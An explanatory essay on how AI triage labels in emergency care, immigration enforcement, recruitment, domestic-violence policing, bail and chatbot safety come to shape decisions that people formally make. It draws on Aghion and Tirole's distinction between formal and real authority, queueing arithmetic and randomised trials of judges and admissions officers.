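# AI triage classifications and human review in decisions about people

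## What is AI triage, and where does a person come in?

AI triage is the use of software to sort people's cases before anyone decides them. Hospitals use it to help choose which patient a doctor sees first, and employers use it to choose which applications a recruiter opens. The software gives each case a triage classification, or label, which is a level, rank or flag that determines how soon the case gets attention, where it goes next, how closely someone examines it, or whether it passes to someone with more power. The substantive decision, such as whether to admit the patient or hire the applicant, comes later, and usually a person makes it.

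### One patient, from arrival to decision

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. Some of the authors work for Danaher and Radiometer, two medical diagnostics companies. An invented patient illustrates the system's steps.

Say a 58-year-old woman walks in with stomach pain. Before any software sorts her, a nurse asks what is wrong, notes how she arrived and which illnesses she already has, and takes her pulse, breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature and blood pressure.

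The software combines these facts with her age and sex to estimate three probabilities: that she will need critical care (meaning she will enter intensive care or die in the hospital), that she will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit her at all. It then applies thresholds, or cut-off points, to those probabilities to recommend a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A high enough chance of critical care or emergency surgery produces level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the chance of admission guides the choice between 3, 4 and 5. The software does all this in a few seconds, using thresholds that people set before she arrived.

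Suppose the system recommends level 4 for her. The nurse sees the recommendation on a screen, with a short plain-language explanation, and may assign that level or a different one. This is the only point where a person's task is to judge the label itself. The assigned level then affects where patients go and how long they wait. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go to the front for immediate evaluation. Those at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area, where staff treat minor problems quickly and often without a bed, while patients at level 3 typically stay in the ordinary stream and wait longer. The woman goes to fast track, where a clinician examines her and decides whether to send her home.

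That clinician makes the decision, but the patient's level 4 label helped determine when and where they meet. At level 2, she would have had a different wait and probably a different first hour of care. Level 4 may have been right, but it shaped part of her visit before the examination began. Labels affect many patients in this way. In the 180 days after each department introduced the system, staff put 35.4% of visits at levels 4 and 5, up from 23.9% in the 180 days before, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. This before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software alone caused the change.

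Cases like hers raise the central question about AI triage, which is how much the label has already determined by the time a person signs the final decision. The rules may give the clinician the sole right to decide while the label strongly influences the outcome in practice. Lawyers disagree about when a label counts as a decision in its own right.

### Where triage comes from

The word *triage* comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Accounts of modern triage usually start with Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French surgeon who joined the Army of the Rhine in 1792, according to *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, and later served as surgeon in chief of Napoleon's Imperial Guard. His principle was to treat the wounded in order of how badly they were hurt, whatever their rank or nationality. By the First World War, French and Belgian doctors behind the front were sorting soldiers because there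 weren't enough surgeons to treat everyone at once. They divided them into those who would probably live without care, those who would probably die despite it, and those for whom immediate care might change the outcome.

American hospitals brought triage into civilian emergency departments in the 1950s and 1960s, when crowding had become a problem. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* quotes three conditions that Iserson and colleagues set for using the term in emergency practice. Resources must be at least moderately scarce. A health professional must assess each patient's needs. And a triage officer must use a system, usually an algorithm or a set of criteria, to decide each patient's treatment or priority.

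Sorting by explicit criteria is therefore much older than AI. As triage has spread beyond medicine, the main change has been to the condition about assessing each patient. In the emergency department, a nurse looks at the woman before the software scores her. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users cannot have staff read every conversation, so software goes first and people see only the conversations it selects.

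The purpose of the sorting can change too. A high rank in a hospital gets a patient help sooner, while a high rank in immigration enforcement draws the attention of officials who may act against the person.

### Five things a label can set

The simplest form of triage puts cases in order. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases caseworkers should look at next. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents about IPIC, contains the ministry's description of the tool. Rules include or exclude records based on set conditions, managers can narrow the results, and the tool lists them in order of priority. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Staff still have to enter any accepted action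 in a separate casework system, because accepting a recommendation does not carry it out.

People disagree about whether IPIC is AI. The Home Office told the regulator that the tool "is not trained", meaning that it follows written rules and has not learned patterns from data. *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by the campaign group Privacy International, treats it as an AI tool, as does *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group. The distinction matters less than it might seem to someone whose file is in the queue, because being at position 4,000 affects them the same way whether a rule or a trained model put the file there.

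A label can also set the route a case takes. Fast track, for example, is a route that determines which staff and equipment a patient gets, as well as how soon. One label often sets both the queue and the route, as the emergency levels do.

Depth of scrutiny is how closely a case is examined once somebody opens it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, lower its priority, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. Only a limited subset of cases gets an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria.

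Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or power, or to an outside body such as the police. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but there can be many steps between a flag and a referral. In June 2025, for example, the company's automated system flagged the account of a user in Canada, and human reviewers had to determine whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. About eight months after the ban, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police alleged that the user killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada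 Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The case was thus subject to two thresholds, one in the software that determined whether a person would look at it and another in a protocol that people applied. The software brought the case to human attention, and people chose not to escalate it. OpenAI has since loosened the second threshold, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. O'Leary also promised periodic reassessment of the first threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

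Last, a label can close a case without review. Often no one actively closes it. Instead, it ranks so low that staff never reach it, or scores too low to become a case at all, like a conversation that OpenAI's systems do not flag. When the Home Office argued against publishing IPIC's criteria, it told the ICO that people who knew them could arrange to be "extremely low priority" and so in effect escape enforcement. A migrant might welcome that result, but a job applicant in the same position has been rejected without a person making the decision.

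Some automated actions aren't triage because they don't prepare a later decision. Constantin also reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence. Ending the chat is itself the outcome, but OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings, and the earlier endings then work like triage labels.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a number that expresses how likely or urgent something is. A category is the group a case is assigned to, such as "urgent" or "routine", and the threshold is the score at which a case moves from one category to the other. Categories don't show how close a case was to the threshold. With a threshold of 70, cases scoring 69 and 5 are both labelled "routine", although someone would look at the first case today if it scored one point higher.

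In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 cases need urgent attention. The software marks 135 cases as urgent, of which 40 are urgent and 95 are false alarms. It marks the other 865 as routine and misses 10 urgent cases among them. Emergency staff call the false alarms overtriage and the missed cases undertriage.

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the software marks urgent, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unmarked, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. Even at these rates, only about 30% of the cases marked urgent are truly urgent, because non-urgent cases are so much more common.

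Suppose a lower threshold lets the software find 47 of the 50 but also raises 285 false alarms. Sensitivity rises to 94%, specificity falls to 70%, and staff have 332 cases to open instead of 135. If they have time for only 135, the extra flags create a new queue that somebody also has to put in order. A threshold therefore reflects how many staff an organisation has and which error it considers worse, as well as any facts about risk.

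Staff who open only the flagged files can count the false alarms, but they will not find the ten missed cases, so they cannot calculate the sensitivity.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A nurse can follow bad advice, such as by assigning a recommended level 4 to a patient who is grey and sweating. A nurse can also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Agreeing with the machine is not in itself a sign of automation bias, since a nurse who checks the patient and agrees with a correct level has done the job properly. Automation bias also does not explain a missed case that no reviewer had the chance to open.

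### Where people review the label

In the table, the entries for emergency care, immigration enforcement and chatbot safety describe the systems discussed above. The entries for recruitment, domestic-violence policing and health insurance describe common arrangements, though practice varies between organisations.

| Setting | What the label sets | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care (Levin and colleagues) | A level from 1 to 5, which shapes queue and route | The triage nurse, before the level takes effect |
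| Recruitment | A rank or shortlist, which affects whose application anyone reads | A recruiter, often only for the upper part of the list |
| Immigration enforcement (ICO) | Which case a caseworker considers next, and for what action | The caseworker, who accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Domestic-violence policing | A risk level, which guides protection and follow-up for the victim | The officer handling the report, sometimes with a specialist unit |
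| Health insurance | Whether a request for treatment gets quick approval or closer examination | A nurse or doctor working for the insurer, for requests that go to review |
| Chatbot safety (OpenAI) | Whether staff look at a conversation at all | Trained reviewers, then investigators for the most serious cases |

The immigration example is the most contested of these. The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up and plays no part in decisions to grant leave to remain, order removal or set bail conditions. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions and "returns", the ministry's word for deportations. The person who had requested the documents also argued that the training guide showed a wider use, but the ICO disagreed. Privacy International also found that officials must explain themselves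 when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject any they think inappropriate.

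## How does a label come to act as a decision?

The rules give the final decision to the Home Office caseworker rather than IPIC, and to the triage nurse rather than the emergency department's software. Economists noticed the same problem in companies well before AI. A chief executive who may veto any project can end up approving nearly all of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A triage label has real authority, or more plainly practical authority, when it determines what happens to a case regardless of the rules.

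### Why the person who signs may not be in control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate must pick one of several projects that look identical at the start, at least one of which would be a disaster. Each can put effort into learning what the projects would yield, and the boss succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who succeeds picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate succeeds, the boss does best to approve the proposal, because the subordinate's favourite is at least tolerable and a blind pick might not be. The subordinate, who has no right to decide, therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

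The boss's expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Here *B* is the value to her of her own favourite project, and *α* (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

In triage, the reviewer is the boss and the software is a subordinate that always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. Suppose a reviewer signs off 100 cases but has time to assess only 20 of them independently, and follows the label in the other 80. If following a label yields on average 90% of the value of the right answer, the reviewer achieves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92% of the best possible result. Guessing on those 80 cases would do worse. Approving without checking can therefore be sensible when the reviewer has no other information. This differs from automation bias, in which the reviewer overlooks available evidence.

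In the model, the boss keeps checking until the gain from a little more checking, (1 − *αe*)*B*, no longer justifies the effort. When labels are worth 90% as much as the right answer, that gain is a tenth of *B*, and at 99% it is a hundredth. Better software therefore gets less scrutiny and more practical authority. That may be fine on average, but it works less well for someone whose case is unusual, because the reviewer decides how much to check based on how good the labels usually are.

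Heavy workloads and tight deadlines also make a boss more likely to approve a subordinate's proposal without fully investigating it. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each one. When she can start investigating only after the proposal arrives, every minute she spends delays the benefit of acting, so the more urgent the decision, the sooner she gives up and approves. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all. Staff in an emergency department on a bad night have both too many cases and too little time.

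Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always keep its managers somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when the boss is too busy to interfere. This part of their theory does not apply to triage software, which works the same way however busy the reviewer is. Overloading a reviewer therefore reduces the reviewer's control with no compensating benefit.

The subordinate in the model also has personal aims, such as an easier job or a better career. Software can depart from its user's aims without having any of its own, because people chose its training data, rules and thresholds, and those people may work for another company. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to advice from commercial AI models. The paper argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority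 even if managers still give formal approval. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that aligns a model with its developer's values. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the prompt described circumstances that justified a change. A customer can rewrite the prompt but can't undo that training. The study used invented management decisions, so it applies to triage only by analogy, but a hospital or employer that buys triage software is in the same position whenever the vendor controls how the software sorts people.

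In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss receives every proposal. Triage happens before a case reaches the reviewer, and a label can gain practical authority by determining who gets seen, making people wait, triggering a fixed response, influencing how the reviewer reads the file, or making disagreement more work than agreement.

### Who gets seen

A recruiter with 200 ranked applications and one free afternoon might open only the top 20. The recruiter has formal authority over all 200 but has information about only those 20. *E* is zero for the other 180, however carefully the recruiter reviews the top 20.

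A ranked list has a cut-off even if nobody sets one, and it depends on how much time the reader has. Suppose a recruiter working down the list has time to open 20 files in an afternoon. The cut-off is then 20, though nobody may have chosen it. If a meeting runs over and the recruiter opens only 12, the next eight applicants go unread, even though their scores, their ranks and the software haven't changed.

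The recruiter still uses judgment to pick three people to interview from the 20, and may pick well and completely overturn the software's order. Because of this, the recruiter can easily feel that they are choosing from all the applicants when they are choosing from only a tenth of them.

### Waiting

When a label only sets the order of a queue, everyone is still seen eventually, but its effect depends on how busy the staff are. A standard queueing calculation gives a rough estimate of that effect.

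One clinician spends an average of 10 minutes with each patient. Urgent patients take up 30% of the clinician's time and routine patients 60%, so the clinician is busy 90% of the time. Patients arrive at random, and consultation times follow an exponential distribution, with many short consultations and a few long ones. The clinician finishes with each patient before calling the next and takes urgent patients first, in order of arrival within each group.

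- **The patient already in the room.** A new arrival finds the clinician busy 90% of the time. With exponential times, the consultation under way has another 10 minutes to run on average, however long it has already lasted. That makes an average of 9 minutes.
- **Urgent.** An urgent patient also waits for the urgent patients already in the queue. If the mean urgent wait is *W* minutes, they represent 0.3*W* minutes of work. So *W* = 9 + 0.3*W*, which gives about 13 minutes.
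- **No triage.** If everyone goes in order of arrival, the work ahead is 0.9*W*. So *W* = 9 + 0.9*W*, which gives 90 minutes.
- **Routine.** A routine patient waits for the 9 minutes, for the urgent patients in the queue (0.3 × 13, or about 4 minutes), for the routine patients ahead (0.6*W*), and for every urgent patient who turns up in the meantime (0.3*W*). So *W* = 13 + 0.9*W*, which gives about 129 minutes once the rounding is undone.

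The average wait over all patients is still 90 minutes, because triage has not added any clinician time. Each routine patient waits 39 minutes longer, and each urgent patient, of whom there are half as many, waits 77 minutes less. This is an excellent arrangement if the labels are right.

If one urgent patient gets the wrong label, she waits 129 minutes instead of 13. That is 39 minutes longer than she would wait if the department had no triage at all, because correctly labelled patients keep going in ahead of her. The clinician reviews the label only after this wait, so even if they see the error at once and have every right to correct it, they cannot undo the delay.

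The same mistake adds much less to a patient's wait in a quiet department. If the clinician is busy 60% of the time and urgent patients are still a third of the load, the waits are 7.5 minutes for urgent patients, about 19 for routine ones and 15 without triage. Under these assumptions, a routine patient waits 1/(1 − load) times as long as an urgent one, which is 2.5 times at 60% load, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. So as a department gets busier over a winter, the label can come to have a several times larger effect on how long patients wait, even if the hospital changes neither its software nor its rules.

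Lowering the threshold also lengthens waits in the busy department. If the department promotes enough patients that the urgent group makes up 60 points of the load, the urgent wait rises to 22.5 minutes and the routine wait to 225 minutes. Fewer urgent patients are mislabeled as routine, but those who are mislabeled wait longer than before.

The numbers are less extreme in real departments, where nurses walk through the waiting room, patients complain or collapse, and staff move people up the queue. The calculation leaves this out, so it is also a reasonable description of queues where nobody can see the people waiting, such as applications or case files.

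### A fixed response: VioGén

Sometimes an organisation decides in advance what will follow from each label. Spain's interior ministry does this with VioGén, the system that police use when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and software turns the answers into a risk level. Until 2025 the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. Each level has its own set of police protection measures, ranging from advice and occasional contact near the bottom to continuous protection at the top. Cases at higher levels are also reassessed sooner. A woman at the negligible level got only the protection that police offer anyone who reports a crime.

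Once the level is final, the protocol mostly determines how much protection the woman gets. An officer who wants to give her more or less has to change the level, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers leave about 95% of the scores unchanged.

That figure is hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that the count misleads if subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. In VioGén, the officer who reviews the score also filled in the questionnaire that produced it. An officer worried about a woman can reflect that worry in the answers, and the resulting score then counts as unchanged.

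According to descriptions of the ministry's protocol, officers may raise the automatic risk level when they see danger that the questionnaire missed. It is less clear whether they may also lower it, since The New York Times wrote more broadly of police overruling the software. If they may only raise it, the 95% of scores left unchanged include every score that an officer thought too high, and the other 5% are only those that an officer thought too low. An upward-only rule makes some sense here because it prevents a sceptical officer from lowering a woman's risk level, but it also prevents officers from lowering an excessive score to free protection for someone who needs it more.

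The same newspaper reported on a judicial review of 98 homicides of abused women, in which 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low, the levels that bring the lightest responses. This finding is serious, but it does not give the system's error rate. Most women in VioGén are at the lower levels, so many of the deaths would fall there even if the scores separated high risk from low risk fairly well. Protection at the higher levels may also have prevented killings that would have made those scores look more accurate. Estimating how many cases a threshold misses requires other data.

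In 2025 the ministry abolished the negligible level, so every woman who enters the system now starts at low or above and gets at least some protection. The reform changed what the lowest label leads to, which helps the women who receive it more reliably than counting on officers to notice a wrong score and override the software. But police must now protect more people, and unless the number of officers grows, someone else will get less protection.

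### How the file reads

A label can shape a decision even when a person opens every file and the label triggers no automatic response. For example, a clinician in a fast-track area who picks up a level 4 patient already knows that a nurse and a computer both classified the problem as minor.

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes how a label could come to act as a decision in hiring. The researchers studied a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool, and interviewed people at the municipality and the vendor for more than ten hours. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The municipality had not installed it yet, so the researchers reasoned about what effects different ways of installing it would have.

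In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each read the CVs and score them on a four-grade scale. Then they meet to draw up a shortlist. The scale is crude on purpose, because they mainly bring their own impressions of the candidates to the meeting.

The municipality could install the tool by keeping this meeting but replacing the separate scoring with the tool's ranking. The same two people could still choose anyone, but neither would have formed a view of the candidates beforehand, so they would naturally start from the ranking. Accepting it would take no effort, while departing from it would mean going through a candidate's scores question by question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the municipality would have left formal authority where it was but removed the step through which the boss became informed.

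This argument rests on the design of the process, and experiments need to test how far reviewers actually follow labels. It does point to a change that a count of human sign-offs would miss, because the same number of people attend the meeting but they arrive with different information.

Recruiters also aren't told how each score was produced. Software scores most of this tool's interviews, but the vendor sends a minority to human evaluators. The software scores each answer separately, whereas a human evaluator's view of an early answer can affect how they judge later ones. Two candidates with the same total may therefore have performed differently, and a recruiter comparing them has no reason to suspect this.

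### When disagreement takes more work: IPIC

Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets a subordinate start projects without asking and can stop them afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. She reverses a choice only when the loss from leaving it alone is larger than the loss from reversing it, so smaller mistakes stand. Anything that increases the loss from reversing a choice lets larger mistakes survive review.

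Rejecting a recommendation can take more work than accepting it. IPIC caseworkers, for example, have to write an explanation only when they reject one, though the requirement differs between versions of the manuals. Suppose, hypothetically, that accepting takes ten seconds and rejecting takes five minutes, including the explanation. A caseworker who doubts 12 of the day's 60 recommendations would need an hour to reject them, and on a busy day could find that hour only by delaying other files.

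In the economists' model, the boss herself loses money when she lets a bad project through. The caseworker, by contrast, has to write the explanation, while the migrant suffers most of the harm from a wrong recommendation. A conscientious caseworker will consider that harm, but nothing in the design of the process encourages it. A caseworker who considered only personal convenience would hardly ever reject a recommendation.

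It is reasonable to ask caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation, because their explanations show managers where the tool goes wrong and the requirement discourages them from departing from it on a whim. The problem is that they do not have to explain why they accept one. A department could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases or by making caseworkers record their own view before they see the recommendation.

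Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. It describes the guidance to caseworkers as unclear and inconsistent, and says "design nudges" encourage them to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also says migrants get no coherent account of what information the tools use or what consequences may follow. Legally, it claims that human review is so limited that the Home Office may in some cases be making decisions by automated means alone. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the tools. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint listed no outcome.

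The Home Office replies that there are no targets and that staff consider every recommendation individually. Both could be true and IPIC could still have a good deal of practical authority, because an official may consider a recommendation for only ten seconds, and may prefer the quicker button even without a target. Equally, a nudge in the design does not prove that caseworkers follow it. To find out, we would need to know how often they accept recommendations that an independent reader of the same files thinks are wrong, and neither the manuals nor the complaint can show that.

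### Tracing the exclusions that no person saw

When several of these mechanisms operate in one process, it becomes hard to tell who decided what. To find out, Brännström and colleagues draw the process as a network in which each step has inputs, outputs and someone or something that performs it. They mark every point where some people continue and others drop out. For each group that drops out, they trace the network backwards and list every step that contributed. If no person with a say over the outcome appears on that path, the software alone excluded the group, even if the policy document requires human oversight.

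They apply this to three ways of installing the recruitment tool. In the lightest version, the tool handles applications and checks mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. The middle version replaces the separate scoring with the tool's ranking but keeps the shortlisting meeting. The heaviest version also removes the meeting, and everyone above a cut-off in the ranking proceeds to a personality test and an interview.

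The table shows the method applied to an invented vacancy. Of 200 applicants, 40 fail a mandatory requirement, and 20 of the remaining 160 go forward to interview.

| Way of installing the tool | What people do before the interviews | Excluded by people | Excluded with no person choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake only | Score all 160 applications, then meet | 140 | 40 |
| Ranking replaces the separate scoring | Meet with a ranked list of 160 | Up to 140 | At least 40 |
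| Ranking replaces the scoring and the meeting | Nothing | 0 | 180 |

The software and its accuracy are the same in all three rows, so testing the tool alone would give the same result for each, even though the number of people it excludes by itself rises from 40 to 180. The final interviews also look the same. In the row where the tool excludes 180 people, the hiring manager still meets 20 candidates and makes a real decision, but has no way to consider the other 180.

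Brännström and colleagues compare the three versions at the ranking stage, where the software in the lightest version excludes nobody. However, an earlier filter for mandatory requirements removes people in all three versions. That may not trouble anyone if the requirement is a driving licence, but if the form misreads foreign qualifications, the 40 people it removes include some whom any recruiter would have kept, and no recruiter will see them.

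Their description of the heaviest version also needs a small correction, based on their own account of the tool. They write that no human assessor sees the candidates below the cut-off, but the vendor's human evaluators will have scored some of those candidates' answers. The exclusion is still automatic, because these evaluators have no say in who proceeds. An organisation should know whether it is claiming that no human saw a candidate's file or that no human could have let the candidate proceed, since these are separate claims.

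The middle row of the table contains a range because a diagram shows only who could have looked. The two people in the meeting have all 160 names in front of them, but if they discuss only the top 40, the other 120 get the same treatment as in the heaviest version. The diagram won't show whether this happened, so an organisation needs a record of which files people opened and what they did next.

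Even before AI, the municipality's staff kept personal notes and did not formally record why they chose the shortlist. Brännström and colleagues judge that an HR manager could not later use those records to find out how a particular decision was made. Using the tool only for intake would not change that, but if its ranking replaced the separate scoring, the manager could get part of an answer. The recruiter, however, would know less about individual candidates. Before the tool, a recruiter could say whether a given candidate met the criteria. In the middle version, the recruiter could answer only in part, and in the heaviest version, could not answer at all for anyone below the cut-off.

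## How far do reviewers follow the label?

A reviewer who opens a case can still ignore its label. Researchers have studied how often people do so in courts, at a child-welfare hotline, in a university admissions office and in the laboratory. In the workplaces studied, labels usually changed some decisions but not most. The rate of agreement between reviewers and the software is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide to how many decisions the labels changed.

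### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose software sorts 1,000 cases into "urgent" and "routine" and gets 950 of them right. Two reviewers each check all the cases and change 50 labels, so both agree with the software 95% of the time, the same rate reported for VioGén. The first reviewer picks the 50 at random. On average, 47.5 of those labels were right and 2.5 were wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 90.5%. The second reviewer changes exactly the 50 wrong labels, which raises accuracy to 100%.

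Suppose the software has accuracy *a*, the reviewer overrides a share *r* of all cases, and a share *q* of those overrides falls on wrong labels. With two categories, the final accuracy is *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1), so overriding raises accuracy only when *q* is above one half. If the reviewer overrides at random, *q* equals the software's error rate, so random overrides do more damage when the software is more accurate. With three or more categories, *q* has to be higher still, because the reviewer can replace one wrong label with another.

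Measuring a label's influence on a decision requires hiding or changing the label while keeping the case the same, and seeing how much the decision changes. That change is the decision's sensitivity to the label. The agreement rate does not measure this influence, because it also counts reviewers who reached the same view independently. The accuracy of overrides does not measure it either, although it does show whether review is improving decisions.

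A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that agreement and sensitivity can differ widely. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula that many American courts use soon after an arrest. The PSA turns a person's age and criminal history into scores for the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation to the judge to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

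*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

Even this effect does not show up in a count of releases. Judges released 705 people on a signed promise in each group, out of 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it, and Imai and colleagues reported little overall impact on decisions. But the mix of people released was different. The formula recommended bail for 195 of the 705 people released without the PSA, and for only 162 of the 705 released with it.

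### Two scores for the same applicant

Hiding a label shows the effect of having one, but not whether an applicant with a poor score would have been admitted with a better one. Researchers can't ethically test this by showing reviewers scores they know to be less accurate. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem by building two models that were about equally accurate overall but often disagreed about individuals.

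The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores, applications had risen, and its admissions office wanted another signal to help staff divide their attention. Both models estimated an applicant's chance of admission from the application form, including grades, essays and activities. They used the same method, but one was trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on the previous two years'. Staff saw each estimate as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to get in.

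For each applicant, a random draw determined which of two models supplied the decile shown beside the file. Admissions officers did not know which model had produced it. The models gave different deciles to 14,305 applicants (73.2%), so for them the draw determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower of two defensible scores.

Which score officers saw made little difference to admission. They admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose scores differed between the models when they saw the higher score, and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The gap of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily explain it. Larger disagreements between the models did not produce steadily larger effects. When the models were three, four or five deciles apart, some estimates showed more admissions with the higher score on display and others showed more with the lower one. Among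 applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and so had the best chance of admission, the average effect was also close to zero.

This is the best test so far of whether experts follow a particular score, but it does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about. Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Only 4% of these applicants get in, so one point is a quarter of their chance. The scores also usually differed only slightly, and 45% of the disagreements were by a single decile. An officer might reasonably treat a 6 and a 7 alike but react quite differently to a 2.

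The experiment also cannot show how much weight officers gave the scores in general. Officers may have mostly ignored them, or used them as a rough guide and disregarded small differences. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this does not support the paper's conclusion that the scores were consequential inputs to the decisions. Both models had been trained to predict the university's own decisions, so their scores would have correlated with admissions even if officers had never looked at them.

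Most importantly for triage, the scores did not route or exclude anyone. The university set no cut-off at any stage, and a person reviewed every application. Officers could use a score to decide which files to read first or to reconsider one they might have passed over. The result therefore applies to reviewers who have the whole file, and may not hold for a recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 200 applications.

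### Bail and sentencing

The admissions scores came without advice, whereas courts often give judges a recommended decision along with the score. Most of the court studies examine simple statistical tools from the 2010s rather than today's AI models, but they include the largest experiments on how officials respond to such advice.

The final results from Dane County show a clearer effect than the interim ones. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, judges released 58% on a signed promise without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of that difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. The trial found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

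Griffin and colleagues offer two reasons as their best guesses. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail may have had little effect on how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have misbehaved if released on a signed promise but not if given low cash bail.

It is hard to tell whether judges were right to depart from the PSA, because nobody can observe how a person who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the randomisation to get around this. The cases with the PSA and the cases without it include about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges with the PSA release more of these people, they must require bail from fewer. The same reasoning applies to people who would misbehave. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in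 error rates between the two groups without knowing either rate.

They found no significant difference. They also estimated that following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did. Even when judges saw the PSA, they disagreed with it in roughly a quarter of cases, which seems to have protected some people from its harsher recommendations.

Overrides were much worse in another setting. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random, so these judges resemble the careless reviewer in the calculation above. The two findings are compatible, since a judge needs less skill to improve on a weak tool than on a strong one. But even experienced professionals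 who have the right to override a tool will not necessarily override it well.

A newer trial tested the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from this trial. The judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended release without bail, they agreed in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. Across all cases, agreement was about 42% without the recommendation and 48% with it.

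That rise of six points is almost the same as in Dane County, although judges there agreed with the PSA far more often to begin with. Anyone comparing only the agreement rates, 48% and 75.5%, would conclude that the tool had much more influence in Dane County.

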